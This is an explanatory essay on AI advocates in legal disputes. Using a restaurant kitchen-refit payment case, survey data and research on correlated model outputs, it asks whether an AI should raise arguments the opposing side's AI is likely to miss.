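# Should an AI advocate raise arguments that the other side's AI is likely to miss?

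## Two opposing parties, one AI model

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues, negotiates or prepares arguments for one party against another. Two opponents can easily use the same one. Suppose a contractor refits a restaurant's kitchen for $60,000. The owner pays $42,000 but withholds the last $18,000 because the job finished five weeks late and the extractor hood does not clear the smoke. The contractor sues for the balance, gives a chatbot the contract and the emails, and asks for the strongest case for payment. The owner gives the same chatbot much the same documents and asks for the strongest case against payment.

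The same model now writes for both parties. For the contractor, it will probably produce the arguments that the work is finished, that the owner cooks in the kitchen every night, and that a poor hood justifies a small deduction at most. For the owner, it will produce arguments about the delay, the defect and the cost of fixing the hood. These are default arguments, the ones a model produces when someone asks for the case without telling it to look further. They won't surprise either party much, since each could get the other's list by asking the chatbot to switch sides. Uncommon arguments are relevant points that rarely or never appear among the defaults. Many are uncommon because they are bad, but some are good, and an AI advocate that finds a good one has to decide what to do with it.

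### How copies of a model are alike, and how they differ

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, fixed during training. The software uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights. So the same points are likely, or unlikely, to appear in the output of both the contractor's copy and the owner's copy, even though the copies share no memory of the dispute and exchange no messages.

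Two parties who use the same AI model may get different answers by chance, but these differences are less useful than one might hope. If a point appears in nine out of ten answers, whichever side asks, both parties will see it about 81% of the time. If a point appears in only one answer out of twenty, both parties will miss it about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and exactly one of them will see it in fewer than one dispute in ten. A shared blind spot is an argument, objection or error that both sides' AIs overlook for the same reason.

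The prompt, meaning the instructions and material a user supplies, makes copies of the same model argue differently. A small change to it is enough to switch the side a copy argues for. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, uses a prompt that asks for the strongest honest argument, in at most 300 words, that a named party should prevail. Changing the name produces an argument for the other party. A second version of the prompt adds the main arguments that each side made in the original case.

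Real opponents have different evidence. The contractor has a site diary and the suppliers' bills, and the owner has photographs and letters from the landlord. If only one party knows a fact, only that party's AI can make arguments that depend on it, even when both sides use the same model. Commercial products also add their own instructions and search different legal databases, so two products running on one model may well cite different cases. Copies of a model start with the same tendencies, but their users' documents lead them to different arguments. How much those arguments still overlap has to be measured.

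### Three acts that one question runs together

Both parties hold papers that contain two easily missed details. First, the contractor's quotation gives a licence number and an expiry date that fell in the middle of the job. Some American states, including California, bar a contractor from suing for payment if the licence lapsed during the work, with narrow exceptions. Second, the owner mentions in an email that the landlord has paid its share of the refit. Landlords often pay such a share only after the tenant certifies that the work is complete and in good order, so the owner may have certified in writing the same kitchen that the owner now calls defective.

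Suppose the contractor's AI notices both and judges that the owner's AI will probably notice neither. Here, the contractor is the AI's client, the party it works for (AI companies often write "principal"), and the owner's AI is the counterpart's AI. The contractor's AI can do three different things.

1. **Arguing.** The AI puts forward an own-side argument, one that favours its client, which the counterpart's AI will not anticipate. Here it advises the contractor to demand the certificate that the owner gave the landlord and to build the case on it.
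2. **Warning.** The AI tells its own client, in confidence, of an opposing-side argument that the counterpart's AI may miss. Here it tells the contractor that the licence may have lapsed, that the whole claim could fail on this, and that the renewal papers need finding before anyone files anything more.
3. **Disclosing.** The AI tells the counterpart or the court of that same opposing-side argument. Here the owner, or the judge, learns from the contractor's own AI that the licence may have lapsed.

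If asked whether an AI should "raise" arguments that the other side's AI is likely to miss, a trial lawyer will think of arguing and probably say yes. Someone worried that two copies of one model will lead a court into error may be thinking of disclosing, which could cost the contractor $18,000. Agreeing that an AI should do one of these doesn't mean it should do another. People tend to overlook warning because the other side never hears it, but a contractor who hears about the licence in time can look for proof of renewal or settle early.

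The labels also depend on which side is asking. For the owner's AI, the licence is an own-side argument and the landlord's payment is something to warn about. If both copies spot the licence, one will present it as an attack and the other as a confidential warning. If both miss it, the judge may decide the case without questioning the contractor's right to sue.

### Court and negotiating table

In a lawsuit, a judge, jury or arbitrator chooses between the two sides. The contractor's argument about the landlord has to persuade the judge, not the owner, and the owner may lose for lack of an answer at the hearing. The AI could tell either the owner or the judge about the licence. The owner could use the point or let it go, but the judge may take it into account regardless of what either party wants.

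If the two parties tried to settle over coffee instead, nobody would decide the dispute for them. Either could walk away, and an argument would matter only so far as it changed what the other would accept. The owner could go home, ask the chatbot about a surprising point and come back with a reply, so surprise wears off faster than in a hearing. A lawyer advises in National Law Review's *Tips For Working with Counterparties using AI Tools in Contract Negotiations* (2026) that the aim should not be to "beat their AI", because a deal needs a common understanding. In a negotiation, disclosing an argument can only mean telling the other party. Many disputes involve both negotiation and a hearing, though, and what the parties will accept in a settlement depends partly on what they expect a judge to do.

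The question doesn't arise when a single neutral model serves both parties, as in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), because that model has duties to both and faces no opposing AI. An AI advocate does face one, and the decision-maker may also be consulting a model. Over 60% of the federal judges in a study covered in Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) had used an AI tool in their judicial work at least once, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. If the decision-maker's tool runs on the same model as the parties' AIs, it may miss the same arguments.

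### Why the AI seldom knows what the other side uses

The contractor's AI sees only the contractor's conversation and any documents supplied with it. The owner may be using the same chatbot, a rival, a legal product whose maker doesn't disclose the underlying model, or a lawyer who distrusts AI. The style of the owner's letters is little help in telling which. *Litigating in the Age of AI* (2026), by the employment law firm Littler, advises defence lawyers to stop treating polished drafting as evidence of legal merit, and polish is no better evidence of which model did the drafting.

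People are not always forthcoming about their AI use either. *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a hearing in southern Illinois where a plaintiff's lawyer kept typing on his phone after the judge's questions and then read out the replies. He first told the judge that he was "just writing notes", and admitted using AI when she asked him outright. She has since barred lawyers from using chatbots to formulate answers in her court, according to *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026). Even colleagues may not know. In a Mississippi fee dispute where lawyers on both sides had filed invented citations, the local co-counsel said that they had not known their own partners were using AI (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, *Sanctions Order*).

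Formal routes to the information exist, but they are patchy. Shah and Levy (2026) write in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, but a yes does not identify the model. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* describes a ruling that went further, holding that a defendant was entitled to know which AI system had received its confidential information from the plaintiff. That ruling rested on confidentiality, and an ordinary invoice dispute may offer no such ground. On access to the conversations themselves, Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* compares two rulings, issued on the same day, that reached opposite conclusions about whether an opponent can obtain a party's AI-generated material. In contract talks, a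 party can simply ask, as the lawyer in the National Law Review recommends, though the answer may not be true.

An AI advocate will usually have to guess which model the other side is using, based on how common the various tools are.

### How often both sides use AI

For lawsuits, the best evidence comes from surveys of lawyers. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) found that 62% of the state's attorneys used AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Among those users, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular specialist tool. Other polls found higher rates. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on responses from more than 700 lawyers, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law firm attorneys use AI at least once a week. The results probably differ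 partly because different groups of lawyers answered each survey. All three figures are far higher than the 21% of legal professionals who had used AI in their practice in 2024, according to a survey reported by Fortune (2025).

These surveys count individual lawyers rather than pairs of opponents, but the Texas figures allow a rough estimate for pairs. If 62% of Texas attorneys use AI and 63% of those use ChatGPT, about 39% of all Texas attorneys use ChatGPT. Two opposing lawyers chosen at random would then both be ChatGPT users about 15% of the time, if their habits are independent. The true share of disputes in which both sides consult the same model could be much lower, because ChatGPT offers more than one model and a lawyer who uses it for some things may not use it on a given case. It could also be much higher, because specialist products may run on the same underlying models and clients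 may consult a chatbot without telling their lawyers.

Court records show the same growth. Shah and Levy ran a text detector over 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 from each year, and it flagged AI-written text in 1.0% of those from 2023, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. It flagged only one complaint in 800 from the years before 2023, so false alarms cannot explain the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such detectors a suspect research method. It also mistakenly treats the sample as filings by people without lawyers, when the sample includes lawyers' complaints and probably over-represents them. A larger limit here is that only plaintiffs file complaints, so the sample doesn't show whether the opposing parties used AI too.

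Shah and Levy also count docket entries, the filings, orders and other events that a court logs in a case. From the years before AI to mid-2025, entries in a case's first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 where a party had no lawyer and from 18.2 to 22.5 where both had one. They describe this as a rise on "both sides", but those sides are two classes of case, and we cannot tell from the counts whether the plaintiff and the defendant in any one case both used AI. One anecdote comes from a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, who recalled opponents without lawyers answering her side's filings within an hour.

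In insurance disputes both sides have AI, but often of different kinds. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 86 of the 93 American health insurers that state regulators surveyed used AI, planned to or meant to explore it. The survey's definition of AI includes older statistical models that cannot generate text. For individual plans, nine insurers were using or considering AI to negotiate out-of-network claims with doctors and hospitals. Businesses and nonprofits now offer patients AI tools for contesting denials and bills, according to *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025). Many insurers reportedly still value injury claims with Colossus, a system of more than 10,000 fixed rules, as a legal technology vendor's product director writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*. A claimant's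 chatbot and a rules-based system have very little in common, so they are unlikely to share a blind spot.

Contract talks look closer to the invoice dispute. *AI-Augmented Contract Negotiation*, an article in the Association of Corporate Counsel's ACC Docket, reports that 52% of in-house counsel actively use generative AI, up from 23% in 2024, and describes tools that automatically mark up the other side's draft. Some negotiators already assume that the two sides' AI systems are similar. The National Law Review suggests running one's own text through AI before sending it to predict how the counterparty's AI will reply, which works only to the extent that the two systems agree.

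## Estimating how far the two sides' arguments will overlap

Researchers have measured how far AI systems agree, though mostly on public debates and exam questions and seldom on lawsuits. The contractor argues that the owner owes $18,000 and the owner denies it, so their cases will differ whatever software they use. The contractor only needs to know whether the owner's AI, when it tries to foresee the contractor's case and find holes in it, will come up with the same points as the contractor's AI. The useful experiments therefore compare AI systems' answers to the same question, or their arguments for the same side.

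### Five models and a thousand essayists

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this. The researchers took 195 debates from the New York Times' Room for Debate, where several invited writers answered one question, and 61 forums from the Boston Review, where commissioned writers replied to a lead essay. This gave them 1,039 short human essays and 448 longer ones. They left out debates whose answers change within a year or so, because the models would be writing later than the humans had.

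GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. In the plain condition, each model received only the question and answered it several times, and the researchers picked one representative main argument per model. In the diversified condition, the researchers asked the model in a single request for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. In the position-guided condition, the model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote from that person's perspective.

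Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments. It then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and the first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and the model agreed with each of them 93% of the time on whether a pair matched.

The main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in that group. Bigger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate the rate for samples of equal size, *m*:

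$$u_i = \frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}, \qquad U = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, and d_i is the number of others that match argument *i*. The denominator of the first fraction counts the ways to fill the other *m* − 1 places in the sample, and the numerator counts the ways that include no match. So u_i is the chance that argument *i* has no match in the sample, and the unique rate U is the average of u_i over the group. Suppose nine people each write one argument and the sample size is five. An argument that nobody else made scores 1. An argument that one other person made scores 35/70, or 0.5, because the sample includes four of the other eight writers. An argument that two others made scores 15/70, or about 0.21.

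In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models said people should maintain basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification or how hygiene standards differ between cultures. The gap was narrower in the Boston Review forums, where 78.6% of the humans' main arguments and 18.4% of the models' were unique.

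The 3.4% figure comes from comparing different companies' models, not copies of one model. It probably overstates how often two single answers would match, because a representative argument leaves out a model's less common answers. The human figure may also be a poor guide to how much lawyers' arguments overlap. An editor who invites five writers usually wants five different opinions, whereas two lawyers reading the same contract have much less room to differ.

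In a lawsuit, each side has little choice of main argument. The contractor has to argue for payment, for example, so supporting arguments are a better guide to overlap. Kim and colleagues compared these in 16 debates where humans and all five models had reached the same main argument. Of the human supporting arguments, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Only 1.6% to 9.1% of any one model's supporting arguments were missing from the other four models' combined arguments. A comparison of pairs of essays, from 26 debates with clear sides, is closer to the contractor's situation. Two essays for the same side by different models shared 60% to 66% of their supporting arguments on average, although the prompt had asked for variety, while two human essays shared 35% to 41%. Essays on opposite sides shared far less, 12.7% for models and 6.5% for humans.

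The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent arguments count, 60.6% of the models' supporting arguments in the 16 debates were unique, as were 94.9% of the humans'. Models often make the same general point with different details, and in court the details may decide the case. For example, "the hood is defective" and "the hood breaches the fire code" might well be rated as strongly overlapping, but they would affect a judge differently.

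Asking the models for varied arguments helped only in part. When asked for variety, a typical model found between 50% and 55% of the distinct main arguments that humans had made, and the five models together found 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. Between 40% and 52% of a model's varied arguments matched nothing that any human in the debate had written. So an owner who asks the chatbot for more arguments will get some beyond the defaults, and the contractor cannot assume that the owner won't find an argument just because the chatbot's first answer omitted it.

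Models may have read the older debates in training. To check whether this explained the results, Kim and colleagues looked separately at six Boston Review forums published between May 2025 and February 2026. All six postdate Gemini's training data, but only one clearly postdates GPT's and only one Claude's, and the other two companies disclose no date. In these forums, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, against 35.6% of the models'. The gap is still wide, though the models' share is almost twice their share across all the forums. Six forums are too few to tell whether models give more varied answers to new questions, which would be worth knowing because every lawsuit is a new question.

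### What little is known about law

Kim and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to legal reasoning. Statutes and precedents limit what anyone can usefully argue, which should make human and model arguments more alike. But a case file contains hundreds of details that a newspaper question lacks, and different readers may notice different ones, which could make their arguments less alike.

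In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, four models argued both sides of 15 appeals that had divided the judges. Three relied mainly on purpose, meaning what a law or rule is for, in 55% to 66% of their submissions. GPT-5.1 did so in only 36%, and relied on the wording almost as often. This is weak evidence of overlap, because two advocates can both argue from purpose but have different purposes in mind. The model that sorted the arguments also matched the human-reviewed labels for the main argument only half the time.

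*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Two of the questions would fit the kitchen dispute. One asked how much unexpected extra cost is reasonable in a $10,000 building contract. At least half of the models' answers were the same figure, while half of the people's answers were $500 or more from their median. The other asked how many weeks a building project may reasonably run past its completion date, and the spread did not differ significantly on that question. The models were told to give only numbers, without reasoning, so the results are not direct evidence about arguments. But they suggest that two AIs in the same dispute may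 reason alike about the price and less alike about the delay.

### A different model on the other side

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so the owner's model may share the blind spots of the contractor's model even if a rival company made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used exam questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings also tended to coincide.

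Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. In the HuggingFace data, a shared company mattered more than accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has announced any connection between them. Someone who picks the strongest model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

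Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", which, like most arguments and unlike exam questions, have no single right answer. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers reflecting its content. A similarity near 1 means two texts are almost alike. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so changing the model altered the answers surprisingly little.

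Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw scores suggest. The original study also did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to, but stopped because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

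Their count of the ideas is more useful here than the scores. In answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river. The rest used many other images, most of them rare, and much of that variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Arguments in a dispute probably follow a similar pattern, in which nearly every model produces the same few arguments and any model occasionally produces one of many rarer ones. The two sides may therefore make the same arguments or different ones, whether or not they use the same model.

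### Agreement compared with what?

Calling two models too similar implies some idea of how similar they ought to be. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the analyst's choice of baseline can decide the result. (Algorithmic monoculture is the situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Nikhil Garg is also an author of *Correlated Errors*, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.)

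The simplest baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are independently right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two models that are each right 80% of the time, this gives 68%. But suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Both models still score 80% overall, and their results on any given question are still independent, but they are now both right or both wrong 72.5% of the time. An analyst who ignores difficulty would mistake the extra 4.5 percentage points for a sign of shared thinking.

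Jo and colleagues reanalysed the exam data with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. They treated every answer option as an item so that the method could account for especially tempting wrong answers. In the Helm data, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. In the HuggingFace data, some of it remained, and the models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at.

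The result also depends on which models are analyzed. When the researchers looked at OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. It emerged only as they added other companies' models. If every model in the set fails on the same questions, the method attributes the failures to the questions' difficulty and measures no excess agreement. Low excess agreement on Helm could therefore mean that the models are independent, or that they are all so alike that the data can't show it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

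For the contractor, the dispute over baselines matters less than it may seem. If the owner's AI misses the lapsed licence, the owner won't have that argument, whether the cause was shared training or the difficulty of the point. Only the overall chance of a miss matters here. The cause matters for predicting what other advisers would do. A human lawyer will probably also miss a point that is simply hard to see, but a point that models miss because of how companies train them may be obvious to the lawyer. An estimate that treats the two alike will be wrong.

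### The chance that the counterpart raises a point

An AI advocate seldom knows who or what is advising the other side, so it has to average over the possibilities. For each kind of adviser the owner might have, multiply the chance that the owner has that adviser by the chance that such an adviser would raise the point, and then add up the results:

P(point raised) = Σ P(adviser) × P(point raised | adviser)

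The figures below, for the lapsed licence, are invented.

| Owner's adviser | Chance that the owner has this adviser | Chance that it raises the licence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Another model | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| A human expert without AI | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.5% |

The human expert is the least likely adviser but accounts for most of the total probability. An advocate that tested only its own model would have estimated the total at 2%, less than a third of the full estimate.

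Surveys of AI use give a starting point for the first column of percentages. If the contractor's chatbot is ChatGPT and the owner has hired a typical Texas attorney, the state bar's figures give roughly 39% for the same product, 23% for other AI and 38% for no AI. With the other figures unchanged, the total rises to about 9.5%. Anything known about this particular owner should count for more than a survey.

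The contractor's AI, or whoever runs it, can measure the same-model rate directly. Open a fresh conversation, supply the documents that the owner is likely to have, ask for the owner's best case and note whether the licence comes up. Then repeat. The prompt must not hint at the point, which is harder than it sounds for someone who already knows it. It also takes many runs to establish that something is rare. If the licence never appears in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 6% or so, and only after about 150 runs without it would 2% be a fair upper limit. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of runs.)

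Such a test measures how often a single answer mentions the licence, but a worried owner will ask more than once. At 2% per answer, ten separate attempts have an 18% chance of mentioning it at least once. An owner who has already thought of the point can ask "Was this contractor properly licensed?" and will find the answer almost at once.

Running the same test on two or three rival models gives a figure for the second row. If nobody can run it, the experiments above are a reason not to set that figure far higher than the first. The human row is the hardest to fill in, and its figure depends more on the subject than on any general rate. For example, a lawyer who handles California building disputes may routinely check the contractor's licence. If 90% of such lawyers would do so, the total in the table rises from 6.5% to 20.5%.

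### Documents, instructions and lawyers

The test above works only if the AI receives the counterpart's documents and not its own client's. Private documents, such as the contractor's site diary, lower the overlap until their holder has to hand them over, but they can also lead the other side's AI to underestimate it. For example, only one line in an email suggests to the contractor's AI that the owner signed a certificate to get the landlord's contribution, so it may conclude that the point is very hard to see. But the owner probably has the certificate, and if they give it to their chatbot with everything else, the chatbot may notice straight away that it contradicts the complaint about the hood.

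Instructions also affect the overlap, perhaps more than the choice of model does. In the position-guided condition of *Argument Collapse*, only 6.8% of the supporting arguments were unique when different models wrote on behalf of the same person, compared with 18.4% when one model wrote on behalf of different people. So a contractor who knows that the owner uses the same chatbot still knows rather little about what it will argue if the owner has given it a long, personal account of the job. The guidance did not make the models' supporting arguments more like the human ones. The overlap between them was 43.8% without guidance and 42.9% with it. Similarly, when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

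Human lawyers can apparently supply arguments that a model tends to leave out or handle less well on its own. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested a model that had read a summary of the arguments from the real case against a copy of itself that had only the facts. With two models as advocates and four as judges, the copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Most of these differences were too small to be significant alone, but it is unlikely that all eight would favor the summary by chance.

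The table has a row for human experts without AI but none for lawyers who use AI and also think for themselves. Its figures therefore leave out anything that AI users add to the AI's list. Suppose that half of the owners who use AI also have a lawyer who studies the file independently and has the same 20% chance of spotting the licence. For those owners, the chance that the point comes up is 1 − (0.98 × 0.80), or about 22%, if the AI is the same model, and 24% if it is another. The total then rises from 6.5% to about 14%. If the lawyer reads the AI's list first and looks no further, the chance falls back towards 2%. On these figures, the way the lawyer works affects the chance more than the choice of chatbot does, but the contractor's AI cannot see which kind of lawyer the owner has.

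## What is lost when both sides miss the same thing, and who else could supply it

A judge who hears the kitchen dispute depends on the contractor and the owner for nearly everything worth knowing about it. Both are biased, but in opposite directions, so each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, considers whether AI could turn this into a "perfect adversarial system", in which opposing AIs produce the best arguments for each side and the right answer becomes clear. Re thinks it is at least as likely that people will stop reading legal reasoning once they know that AI can argue well for almost anything. The perfect system would also require the two AIs to find the best arguments between them, and two copies of one model may miss the same ones.

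Since the 1980s, economists have studied when opposed parties keep a decision-maker well informed. Their theories rely on assumptions that can fail when the two advocates share a blind spot.

### Why opposed advocates inform a judge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) is about parties who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If only the contractor addresses the judge, and the judge knows that contractors have licence records, some better than others, a contractor with a spotless record will show it. The judge can infer that a contractor who shows nothing has some blemish, so a contractor with a slight blemish has a reason to show the record too, to avoid being taken for a worse one. The same reasoning applies to each worse record in turn, until only a contractor with the worst record has reason to stay silent, and the judge can infer the record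 from that silence. The judge can therefore learn the record without hearing from the owner, but has to know that licences matter and what a contractor would want to hide.

A judge who knows neither can still decide correctly if the parties' interests are opposed enough. Suppose the judge is about to award the contractor $18,000 when the full facts would justify nothing. The owner will produce those facts because doing so saves $18,000. If the judge is about to award too little, the contractor has the same reason to speak. Any wrong award costs one of them money, and that party can correct it.

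This works only if the party with a reason to speak also knows what to say. The owner would want to tell the judge about the lapsed licence, but won't know about it if the owner's AI missed the expiry date. The contractor may know but prefers to keep quiet. Even a suspicious judge can help only by thinking to ask about licences.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Shin found that hearing the parties is better, even if the lone investigator knows as much as the parties do on average, because the arbitrator can learn something from a party's failure to prove its case. In a much simplified example, suppose either party is equally likely to be in the right, and whoever is in the right can prove it if their advocate finds the proof. The contractor's advocate finds it 80% of the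 time and the owner's 40%. When neither proves anything, the arbitrator should rule against the contractor, whose advocate would probably have found proof if there were any. The arbitrator then errs only when the contractor is right and the advocate misses the proof, which happens in 10% of all cases (0.5 × 0.2). An investigator working alone with the average success rate, 60%, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and guesses wrong in half of them, or 20% of all cases.

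If both parties instead have the same AI, each finds proof 60% of the time. Silence is then equally likely whoever is right, so the arbitrator has to guess when neither party offers proof, and the error rate is 20% again. In this example, all of the advantage of hearing the parties came from one advocate being better than the other. A 1996 working paper by Shin traced this advantage to increasing returns, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more a further improvement helps.

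The arbitrator also has to know roughly how good each advocate is at finding relevant points. If AI advocates find a certain kind of point only one time in twenty, their silence is very weak evidence that there is no such point to make. An arbitrator who takes two long, polished submissions as proof of a thorough search will be far too confident that nothing was missed.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* why anyone would pay two partisans to search for evidence when one neutral investigator could search for both sides. In the simplest version of their theory, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so pay can depend only on the decision. Each side may have evidence in its favour. Looking for one side's evidence costs K and succeeds with probability x. If evidence is found for only one side, that side wins, while evidence for both or neither leads to a compromise.

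Suppose a neutral investigator receives w whenever one side wins outright. Searching on one side earns the reward with probability x. Searching on both earns it with probability 2x(1 − x), the chance that exactly one search succeeds. The second search is worth its cost only if

$$\left[2x(1-x) - x\right]w \ge K, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w \ge \frac{K}{x(1-2x)}$$

At x = 0.3, the neutral investigator's reward must be at least 8.3 times the cost of a search, K. At x = 0.5 or above, no reward is large enough, because a second finding is at least as likely to cancel the first as to make up for its absence. An advocate who earns the reward, w, only when their own side wins does not face this problem. The condition for them is x(1 − x)w ≥ K, so at x = 0.3 a reward of 4.8K is enough. The expected payment is then 2K for two advocates, against 3.5K for the neutral investigator.

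The theory assumes that people who search harder find more. For a point that the model misses 98 times in 100, x is 0.02, and the reward would have to be worth about 51 times the effort of searching. Running the same prompt again takes little effort, so it may sometimes be worthwhile. But if the model almost never produces the point, extra effort will just find the same arguments again, however high the stakes are.

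None of this proves that adversarial procedure is better than inquisitorial procedure. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), where parties can misrepresent the evidence but doing so has some downside for them, which procedure is better depends on the conditions. But American and British courts rely on the parties, so it matters what happens when the parties' advisers think alike.

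### Arguments that their own side never finds

Suppose the contractor's AI overlooks the certificate that the owner probably gave the landlord. Nobody else will raise it, because the owner has good reason to keep quiet, the judge has never seen the certificate, and a lawyer's duties of disclosure seldom cover such a fact. The contractor loses the use of that argument whether the owner uses the same model, a rival model or no AI.

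An AI advocate therefore has a reason to look harder for its own client's arguments, whichever AI the other side uses. If it finds a good argument in only 5% of attempts, a client who asks once will go without it 95% of the time. The other side's choice of AI does affect whether the argument will surprise them if the contractor's AI finds it.

### Errors that both sides overlook

The lapsed licence is different because it is a flaw in the contractor's case that the owner would gladly expose. It goes unnoticed only if both advisers miss it.

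Let p be the chance that each adviser notices an error, so that each misses it with probability 1 − p. If the two are independent, both miss it with probability (1 − p)². To allow for dependence, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each adviser's score then has variance p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss minus (1 − p)². The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, which gives

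$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-p)^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose each adviser catches 70% of errors (p = 0.7). Out of 1,000 errors, the first adviser misses 300. An independent second adviser catches 210 of those, so both miss 90, or 9% of the total. If the correlation between the advisers is 0.8 (r = 0.8), the second catches 42 and both miss 258, or 25.8%. With r = 1, the second catches none, and both miss 30%, the same as one adviser alone.

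Two copies of a model can be correlated even though they share no memory and pick their words at random, because the model nearly always detects some errors and hardly ever detects others. Suppose it detects 70% of errors with probability 0.97 and the other 30% with probability 0.07, so that it detects 70% on average. For any particular error the two copies succeed or fail independently, yet both miss the same 26% of all errors (0.7 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.93²), and the formula gives r = 0.81. Nearly all the errors that both miss belong to the hard 30%.

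These values of r are illustrations. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for flaws in real legal cases, and the experiments on overlap mostly measured other things. The formula also assumes that both advisers are equally good at noticing the error, which may be too pessimistic. The contractor's AI is writing the case, while the owner's AI is attacking it and may well find more errors because it is prompted to look for them. If the owner's AI notices 90% of the errors, both AIs can miss at most 10% of them, however similar the two are.

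A low chance of noticing errors (p) can do as much damage as a high correlation between the two advisers' misses (r). Two independent advisers who each notice 10% of errors will both miss 81% of them. The Mississippi fee dispute, in which lawyers on both sides filed invented citations, looks more like a case of low p than of high r.

Tom Withers III, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the City of Aberdeen over payment for his work in another case. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that in November 2025 the court could not find some of the authorities cited in the two sides' briefs. The out-of-state lawyers on both sides admitted relying on AI without checking its output. On June 8, 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and ordered them to pay between $1,000 and $3,500 each. She also barred the two who had used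 AI from appearing in her district for two years.

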